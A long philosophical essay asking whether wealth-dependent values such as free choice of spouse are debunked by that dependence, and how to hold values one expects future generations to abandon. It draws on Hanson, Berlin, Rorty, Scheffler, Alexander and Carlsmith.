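Wealth distorts people's judgment when it hides the results of their mistakes. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Later research found no such link, but many British parents had come to prefer not vaccinating their children. They could act on that preference for years without noticing any harm, because their rich country had vaccinated most other children and very few parents had ever seen a child die of measles. In 2012 and 2013 an outbreak centred on Swansea infected more than a thousand people, and one man died. Parents in a village that lost children to measles every few years would have learned the danger much sooner.

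Wealth can also enable a value by removing fear or want that had suppressed it. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes first worked in the 1960s in Alto do Cruzeiro, a shantytown in north-eastern Brazil. So many babies died there that mothers held back their affection from sickly ones and often buried them without weeping. Decades later, after clean water, health workers and government payments to poor families had cut the death rate, Scheper-Hughes found mothers who had fewer children and grew attached to each of them from the start. It is likelier that hunger and the expectation of loss had kept the earlier mothers from loving weak babies as they loved strong ones than that prosperity let the later mothers indulge a delusion.

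Some well-founded beliefs depend entirely on wealth. Physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012 because rich countries had paid for the Large Hadron Collider. In a poor world, nobody would have had good reason to be sure that the particle existed. Here the dependence on wealth counts in the belief's favour, because the money paid for a way to check it.

It is harder to show that poverty makes people worse at thinking in general. In 2013 Anandi Mani and colleagues reported that sugar-cane farmers in Tamil Nadu did better on reasoning tests after the harvest, when they had money, than before it. In 2016 Leandro Carvalho and colleagues found no such difference between poor Americans tested before payday and those tested after. The evidence about fear is more relevant to values, because Buchanan and Powell argue that signs of danger make people clannish.

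Wealth may both enable and distort a value. A pension frees Ana's parents from treating her marriage as insurance for their old age, so they can think about whether she will be happy. But the pension may also hide a problem, if people who marry as they please have too few children to pay for the next generation's pensions.

One way to separate the two effects is to ask what would happen if the people who hold a value had to live with its consequences. When the outbreak reached Swansea, parents queued for the vaccine. They had already wanted healthy children, and the outbreak showed them they had been wrong about how to keep them healthy. But people can also abandon a value under hardship without learning anything. A family that sells a daughter into marriage during a famine has learned nothing new about whether she should have a say. So the fact that Ana might give up her belief if she were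 starving would not count against it.

### What adoption by rich societies tells us

The rule of probability that applied to the intolerant creed also applies here. Suppose Ana has weighed the arguments about marriage, leaving aside how many people agree with her, and is 50% confident that couples should choose. Then she learns that rich societies have adopted this value. Her conclusion should depend on how likely they were to adopt it if it is right and how likely if it is wrong.

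| Chance of adoption if the value is correct | Chance of adoption if it is mistaken | Ana's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% |

If 100 values each had an even chance of being correct, rich societies in the second row would adopt 45 of the 50 correct ones and 15 of the 50 mistaken ones. So 75% of the values they adopted (45 of 60) would be correct. In the first row, they would adopt 45 of each, so adoption would give Ana no evidence about whether a value is correct.

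This also limits how far a debunking argument should lower her confidence. Suppose she had assumed the second row applied and was therefore 75% confident. If she then learns that wages and pensions would have produced the same consensus whether it was right or wrong, she should return to 50%. She should go lower only if she has reason to think wealth favours mistaken values over correct ones, as in the third row. The vaccine scare is an example, because wealth removed the evidence that would have corrected people.

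Michael Huemer and Cofnas disagree, in effect, about which row describes liberal values. Huemer argued in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that societies have become more liberal because liberalism is correct. By liberalism he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Over several centuries, societies around the world have become more liberal about slavery, war, torture, execution, women's votes and much else. Huemer thinks this happened too fast for genetic evolution to explain, and that if each change had a separate cultural explanation, their common direction would be a coincidence.

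Cofnas offers a single explanation that doesn't need moral truth. Most people dislike being robbed, bullied or killed, so majorities tend to make rules against such treatment when they have the power. He agrees with Boehm that foragers did this when they joined forces against would-be tyrants. Majorities took much longer to do it in farming states, where peasants faced the king's army. Later, as societies became richer and better policed, violence became rarer, and people who seldom saw it became more sensitive to it and more empathetic.

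When one group won better treatment, it inspired others to demand the same. An enslaved woman called Bett sued for her freedom and won after hearing the words "All men are born free and equal" in the Massachusetts constitution of 1780. Cofnas asks why American revolutionaries who had supposedly recognised a truth about equality didn't apply it to the people they enslaved. Self-interest explains this more easily than the recognition of such a truth does.

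He also doubts that the whole trend is a change in values. Huemer reports that Europe's murder rate fell from 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. The American rate has roughly halved since the 1990s, but nobody thinks that Americans disapproved of murder much less in 1990. A warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people notorious for their wars, told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies. Cofnas concludes that the spread of liberal values supports neither side by itself, as in the first row of the table.

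Cofnas's explanation works best where people won rights for themselves. It works less well for animals, which can't demand anything, although he notes that concern for them has grown in much of the world. Here he has to rely on empathy, which he argues evolved because it helped people care for relatives and exchange favours, so beliefs based on it are open to debunking too. The philosopher Colin Marshall replies that empathy is a way of perceiving moral truth. Even without that claim, Cofnas's argument has a problem, because someone who feels for an enslaved person notices suffering that a planter may find it convenient to overlook, and the suffering is real however the feeling evolved.

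Huemer's argument requires reflection to have caused much of the change in values. We can't tell from a trend whether it did, because wages, policing and the demands of the oppressed would have pushed in the same direction. I would put the figures between those in the first two rows. If rich societies adopt correct values 90% of the time and mistaken ones 70% of the time, their adoption of a value should raise Ana's confidence in it from 50% to about 56%.

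### Why rarity is weak evidence

Hanson also stresses how unusual present values are. But literacy and science were once rare too, and few people think that counts against them. In 1820 only about one adult in eight could read, and for most of history nobody did anything much like modern science. Both became common in societies that could spare children from the fields and pay people to study. Séances to talk to the dead were also rare before well-off Victorians took them up, and their novelty doesn't count in their favor.

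How rare a value is also depends on whether one counts years or people. Humans have been foragers for most of the time they have existed, but relatively few of the people who have ever lived were foragers. The demographers Toshiko Kaneda and Carl Haub estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, about 9 billion of them before 8000 BCE and about 15 billion since 1850.

The number of poor societies that rejected a value may still seem to count against it. Suppose a poor society would reject a correct value 90% of the time and a mistaken one 95% of the time. If Ana is 75% confident that her value is correct, learning that one such society rejected it should lower her confidence to about 74%. If she treated a hundred such rejections as independent evidence, her confidence would fall to about 1%.

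That would be a mistake if the hundred societies all rejected the value for the same reason, for example because old people everywhere depended on whom their children married. The same rule applies to Ana's side. Rich countries have copied one another's laws, films and schoolbooks, so agreement among fifty of them is much weaker evidence for her view than fifty independent judgments would be.

### If there are no moral facts

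Until now Ana has assumed that some answer about marriage is correct whatever anyone thinks. Street concludes that no answer is correct in that way. On the view she favours, what a person has reason to do depends on the values they already hold, once they have tested those values against one another and against the facts. A broken leg is bad for someone because they value not having one and still do after thinking it over. On this view, it doesn't matter that evolution gave them the value.

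On such a view, Ana's values help determine what is true for her, so showing that wealth caused them does not show that they are unconnected to the truth. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Showing that table manners come from convention does not debunk them, since convention is what makes them good manners.

People can still make mistakes on this view. The parents who refused the vaccine cared more about their children's health than about avoiding an injection, so they were wrong by their own standards. Wealth can keep people from learning facts or free them from fear, and Ana still has reason to find out which it has done to her. She might discover, for example, that she cares more than she realised about her parents' opinion of her husband.

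Neither the villagers nor Hanson's distant descendants can then be right about marriage in a way that makes Ana wrong. If the descendants disapprove of her, they are judging her by their values. She can judge them by hers, but she can't say that they have missed a truth that holds for everyone. Many philosophers find this unacceptable. Street notes that realists think Hitler was morally depraved whatever stance he or anyone else might take, even on reflection. On her view, a persecutor whose cruel values survived every test against his other values and the facts would not be making a moral mistake by his own standards.

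Someone might go further and hold that no moral claim is true in any sense. Caplan points out that a moral nihilist can agree that evolution explains away our belief in the value of life. On this view, neither a nihilist who prefers the village's rule nor Ana, who prefers her own, could defend that preference by saying the rule is right. Each could appeal only to what they want.

Ana may want values that she would keep in hard times, just as people want friends who would stay when things get hard. If so, a value's dependence on wealth counts against it for her, whatever the truth about morality. She might find that she would let her parents choose her husband if the family's survival depended on it, but would still think it unacceptable to beat a daughter until she agreed.

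## How to hold values that one expects to disappear

Suppose Ana has looked into the matter and still thinks people should choose their own spouses. Then she reads Hanson and comes to expect that in 300 years parents will again choose for their children almost everywhere, and that few people will see anything wrong with it. This has no bearing on whether she is right. But she spends her weekends at a shelter for women who have run away from forced marriages, and she begins to wonder how much point there is in that work.

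Someone who expects her values to disappear may doubt whether she can hold a conviction wholeheartedly once she sees it as a product of her time. She may also doubt whether it makes sense to work for something that will be lost.

### Convictions without guarantees

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended the freedom to choose among many conflicting ends. He allowed that this ideal might be "only the late fruit of our declining capitalist civilization", which earlier ages had not recognised and which posterity would regard with "curiosity, even sympathy, but little comprehension". Hanson imagines our descendants looking back on us in much the same way. Berlin did not think this was a reason for scepticism. "Principles are not less sacred because their duration cannot be guaranteed," he said, and he suspected that people who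 want eternal values are longing for the certainties of childhood.

Berlin ended by quoting "an admirable writer of our time", the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that civilised people differ from barbarians in their ability to "realise the relative validity of one's convictions" and still stand up for them. Schumpeter meant something narrower than Berlin did. The fuller passage, in Harper's Magazine's *Schumpeter–Standing for Convictions in a Democracy* (2010), concerns democracy as a method of government. Schumpeter argued that because the method doesn't always produce the same results, rational allegiance to it presupposes "certain states of society" in which it works in ways we approve. Someone who agrees can defend elections in Switzerland while expecting them to go badly in a country in civil war.

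The theologian Schubert Ogden, in *The Notebooks of Schubert Ogden*, follows the philosopher Michael Lynch in reading the line as a reminder that we and our whole group may be wrong and should be open to revising our views. Ana can accept that free choice of spouse may work badly where old people without a son-in-law starve, that it may die out, and that she may be mistaken about it. She can still think the shelter is better than the homes the women fled.

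Berlin thought some of his values were more fragile than others. He believed that only a small minority had ever demanded the greatest possible liberty, and that most people at most times would trade it for security, status or rewards in the next world. But he also thought that some limits had held so widely and for so long that they had become part of what we mean by a normal human being. His examples were rules against torture, against declaring people guilty without trial, and against ordering children to denounce their parents. If he was right, Hanson's forecast threatens extensive liberty much more than these basic protections. But from the thirteenth century to the eighteenth, courts in much of Europe routinely used torture to get confessions, so even these protections may be less durable than he thought.

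### Is such loyalty arbitrary?

In *Liberalism and Its Critics* (1984), the political philosopher Michael Sandel asked why anyone should stand unflinchingly for convictions that are only relatively valid. People who support their hometown football team don't think the next town's supporters are mistaken. If Ana's view of marriage is like that, she has no justification for hiding runaway daughters from parents whose view merely differs from hers.

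The philosopher Richard Rorty answered Sandel in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989). He thought the word "only" misleads because it suggests that we could have had a better kind of conviction, one we could justify to everyone. In his view, any belief like that is too banal to be worth defending. People can know that historical accident gave them a belief and still think it worth dying for. He also held that liberals have no neutral ground from which to prove their case to someone who shares none of their starting points, which many critics found hard to accept. Rorty's autobiographical essay *Trotsky and the Wild Orchids* (1992) reports the Marxist critic Terry Eagleton's charge that Rorty's ideal intellectuals would take a "cavalier, laid-back attitude to their own belief" while the masses went on saluting the flag.

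Eagleton's charge is partly a claim about psychology, and there is some evidence on it. Rorty had guessed that the Danes and Italians who hid Jews from the Nazis usually thought of them as fellow Jutlanders, fellow Milanese or fellow parents, and less often as fellow human beings. In 1995 the political theorist Norman Geras went through the testimony of rescuers and found that many said they had taken enormous risks because of convictions about all of humanity, the reason Rorty had played down. But that doesn't mean they expected those convictions to last, since a person can believe that everyone deserves protection and also expect most people in 2400 to disagree.

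Sandel's question has a more direct answer. If someone asks Ana why she opened the door to a woman last Saturday, she'll say that the woman was terrified and had a broken wrist, not that she herself was born in a rich country. Ana's birthplace may explain why she sees this as a reason to help, but the reason itself is the woman's fear and injury. The football supporter, by contrast, can cite little besides having grown up in the town. Ana's reason won't move someone who cares nothing about broken wrists, and Rorty would say that no argument will.

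### Worth and duration

If a woman slept safely in a shelter on Saturday, that will remain true even if every such shelter has closed by 2400. In 1971 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that happens in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now won't matter then.

Some activities do have their point in the future. A man who plants an avenue of oaks is working for people he will never meet, and if he knew that a motorway would cover the site in ten years, he would be sensible to plant something else. Much of what Ana does has its point in the present, like Saturday night, but she also campaigns for changes in the law that will take a generation to have their full effect.

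The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people depend on the future more than they realise. He asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also used P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no more babies are born. Infertility would not shorten anyone's life, but Scheffler conjectured that many people would still lose heart, and that even music and good food might seem less worthwhile. His evidence is how readers expect they would feel, which people often predict badly. Susan Wolf, in a comment published with his lectures, thought people might instead turn to looking after one another.

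Hanson's future is much less bleak than James's because it contains plenty of people. A cancer treatment discovered now could save patients in an Amish-like society as well as it saves ours. Ana faces the loss of successors who care about the same things, which threatens the point of her campaign far more than the point of the research.

Scheffler had argued earlier that valuing something normally involves wanting it to continue, and that it is hard to make sense of someone who values a thing but doesn't care whether it survives. Ana's sadness about 2400 is therefore not a mistake that Nagel's argument could correct. The shelter is worth running even if nothing like it lasts, but because she cares about it, she wants it to last.

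In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen defended a bias toward keeping valuable things even when slightly better ones could replace them. Few people would let a sculptor smash a fine old statue to make a slightly finer one from the marble. Cohen thought this reluctance reasonable, because we value the particular thing and not just the amount of value in it. He was a socialist and wanted to protect only what is good, so his argument doesn't defend existing injustice. On his view, even if our descendants' world contains as much good as ours, it won't fully make up for losing ours.

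Ana's great-grandmother could have said the same. Her village had its wedding songs and its skill in matching families, and modern marriage ended most of that. Our descendants will also have things they value and want to protect, possibly from people who want to bring the dreamtime back.

### Resisting the return

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, accepted Hanson's forecast and hated it. He used the name Moloch, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, for a pattern in which competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who give it up win, and the others have to copy them, until everybody has lost it and nobody is ahead. In one of his examples, rats reach an island full of food and spend their days making art. They multiply until food runs short, one sect drops art to forage longer, and after some generations no rat makes art.

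Alexander thinks several things have slowed competition's erosion of human values. Resources are plentiful for now, as they are for seabed creatures when a dead whale sinks to the bottom, and this is how he understands Hanson's dreamtime. Bodily limits also restrain exploitation. Slave-owners, for example, gained nothing by starving slaves, because starving people can't work. Firms have to please customers, politicians have to please voters, and people can sometimes agree on rules. He expects technology to use up the surplus, get around bodily limits and let firms do without human workers. His answer is a "Gardener", a superintelligent machine that shares human values and can suppress every rival. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that he is too pessimistic, because even slightly unselfish competitors can do much better than his examples suggest.

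In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith says that Alexander doesn't clearly enough separate rivals who would all rather stop competing from rivals who, like Shulman's Locusts, are already doing what they want. The rats who gave up art for fear of starvation would gladly sign a treaty to stop competing, but an Amish couple with seven children would gain nothing from one because they already live as they want. Hanson's forecast is largely about people like this couple. Resisting it by force would mean telling them how many children to have, which conflicts with Ana's original wish that people run their own family lives.

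Carlsmith compares this sort of control to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He fears tyranny, and also that a world which suppressed all dangerous competition would stop exploring and learning. He also asks whether unlimited competition would be as empty as Alexander expects. He suggests that the winners would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and that consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself, though he has less hope for pleasure or for kindness to the weak. He still concludes that the best futures need some limits on competition.

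Berlin would have distrusted the Gardener. He blamed the belief in a final solution, in which all good things fit together, for the slaughter of people "on the altars of the great historical ideals", among which he counted the happiness of future generations. Alexander could reply that the alternative is to lose art, love and perhaps consciousness. But someone who believes that will accept almost any sacrifice to prevent it, as Berlin feared.

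### Saving part

Hanson advises choosing what one cares about most and attaching it to a way of life that can grow. The philosopher Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) describes how the Crow, in what is now Montana, did something similar. In the late nineteenth century, Plenty Coups and other Crow leaders saw that the buffalo and the old life of hunting and raiding were ending. They sided with the United States against their traditional enemies, the Sioux, and Plenty Coups later urged young Crow to get an education. The Crow kept part of their homeland, but Plenty Coups told his biographer that nothing happened after the buffalo went away. Crow warriors had proved their courage in battle, for instance by striking an armed enemy with a stick, and they could no longer do this on a reservation.

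Alexander doubts that any such bargain will hold. The blogger Warg Franklin wanted a traditional, centrally ruled society that would keep markets, war and the spread of ideas under control. Alexander objects that rivals outside it would go on competing, so the people inside would have to give up more and more of what they had set out to protect. This happened to the Crow, who had to cede more land in the decades after they sided with the United States.

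Compromise also differs from the revision that Ogden and Lynch recommend, in which Ana would drop a belief because she had learned that it was flawed. If she drops it because it will lose out in competition, she still has her reasons for holding it, and she may find it hard to teach her children a rule that she adopted because it was likely to last.

Before Ana gives up any of her values, she should check which ones are in danger. The Amish, whom Hanson considers a likely model for the future, choose their own spouses, provided they marry within the church. Many Haredi couples meet through matchmakers, but either person can refuse. So Ana's view of marriage could survive among people with very large families, though in a narrower form that excludes marrying an outsider or someone of the same sex. Open inquiry, the value Hanson himself likes most, is in much more danger.

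### Letting go

An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested that people should work out how likely they are to lose, accept it, and "then just have our values, whatever they are". Carlsmith had just read out Louise Glück's poem "Witchgrass", in which a weed tells a gardener that the garden was "not meant to last forever in the real world" and that the weed will still be there when only the sun, the sea and the wide field are left.

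One response is to accept that the values will disappear and act on them now, which coerces nobody. Ana, who helps at a women's shelter, could stop worrying about the year 2400 and give the time to the women who come there. This seems right for some values. A man who loves string quartets can accept that one day nobody will play them, and enjoy the one he is playing.

Acceptance is harder to justify when other people bear the loss. If parents in 2400 beat their daughters until the daughters agree to marry, Ana will have accepted a harm that falls on somebody else. Berlin, explaining the views of the French liberal Benjamin Constant, asked whether a man who accepts his own oppression "with detachment or irony" is any less oppressed. Ana's detachment wouldn't make the daughters any less oppressed either.

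Accepting the forecast may make it come true. If everyone who values free choice concludes that it is doomed and stops defending it, it will disappear sooner, and observers may wrongly attribute its loss to birth rates.

### Leaving it to the heirs

Ana could instead try to pass on what she values, along with the arguments for and against it, and let later generations decide. In 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, Carlsmith says that people who may be misunderstanding the deepest questions can at least help future generations, who may be wiser and have more time, answer them.

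A value can return after its last holder has died if someone has kept a record of it. Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of the Alaskan language Eyak, died in 2008 after working for years with the linguist Michael Krauss to document it. She could not have planned for Guillaume Leduey, a French student not descended from her, who taught himself Eyak from the published materials and went to Alaska in 2010 to help revive it.

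In his 2024 essays on otherness and control, Carlsmith asks how far people should trust successors who differ from them. Much of the fear of AI comes from the thought that a powerful being with slightly wrong values would produce a worthless future. He points out that other humans, including our great-grandchildren, also have slightly different values. Anyone who applies this thought consistently may end up wanting to control them too. *Joe Carlsmith* (2024), a podcast interview about these essays, discusses how to avoid ending up like Stalin in the urge to control the future. Parents have always left the world to children they could only partly shape, and most don't see them as usurpers.

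But parents usually hope that their children will choose freely, and Hanson's forecast casts doubt on this. If he is right, the people deciding in 2400 will come mostly from whichever communities grew fastest, rather than simply being wiser versions of Ana with time to reflect. Strict upbringing may be part of how those communities grew, and leaving the choice to them could mean leaving it to birth rates. To really decide, heirs need libraries, some schooling about how other people live, and a way out of the community they were born in. A person who wants to leave the choice to them will first have to resist groups that would abolish these things.

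### Forecasts and effort

Hanson's 2009 forecast on Overcoming Bias holds only if no strong central controls prevent it. Similarly, in March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die of Covid-19 if nobody did anything about it. People then stayed at home, and far fewer died in the first wave. That didn't refute the estimate. The researchers had to model separately how well staying at home would work.

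Ana can likewise use birth rates to estimate the odds that her values will disappear if nobody resists. To decide whether to resist, she also needs the odds if people do. Hanson predicts that the dreamtime's defenders will fail, but he gives no argument for this. The obstacles to coordination described earlier are evidence that resistance is hard, but they don't show that it makes no difference.

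Suppose that free choice of spouse has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years if nobody makes an effort to preserve it, and a 5% chance if many people do. The effort will probably fail, but in 100 worlds like this one it would make the difference in four. An effort that raised the chance from 50% to 54% would also make the difference in four, so it would be worth as much. Low odds are a reason to give up only if they mean that effort achieves less. Someone who can raise the chance from 99% to 99.5% has much less reason to work than someone who can raise it from 1% to 5%, even though survival is far more likely in the first case.

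If an effort would raise the chance that free choice survives from 1% to 5%, and that survival would be worth *V*, the effort is worth 0.04*V* on average. It makes sense if the resources it uses are worth less than that. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the effort raised the chance only to 1.1%, it would be worth a fortieth as much, and a person who badly wants to act can easily persuade herself that the 5% figure is right.

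Hanson's essay also gives a reason to act now. He thinks our era's choices may have permanent effects, and he expects worldwide coordination to be much harder once people have spread across space. If the same effort would raise the odds of success by four percentage points today and by a tenth of a point in 500 years, it does forty times as much today. So someone who believes the dreamtime is short should give more weight to what people do in it. MacAskill has argued against assuming that we live at an especially influential time, because there may be a vast number of later centuries, any of which could matter more. Hanson could answer that rapid growth cannot go on for long, which makes this period unusual however many centuries follow it.

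Unusual influence also makes mistakes worse. Suppose the plan with a 5% chance of success is a world government that brings a 10% risk of permanent tyranny. If that tyranny would be more than two-fifths as bad as survival would be good, the plan does more harm than good on average. Ana might do better with a modest plan, such as a legal right to leave one's family with enough money to start again. If this raised the odds only to 3% but carried no risk of tyranny, it would be the better choice as long as permanent tyranny were more than a fifth as bad as survival would be good. Voters could also repeal it if it worked out badly.
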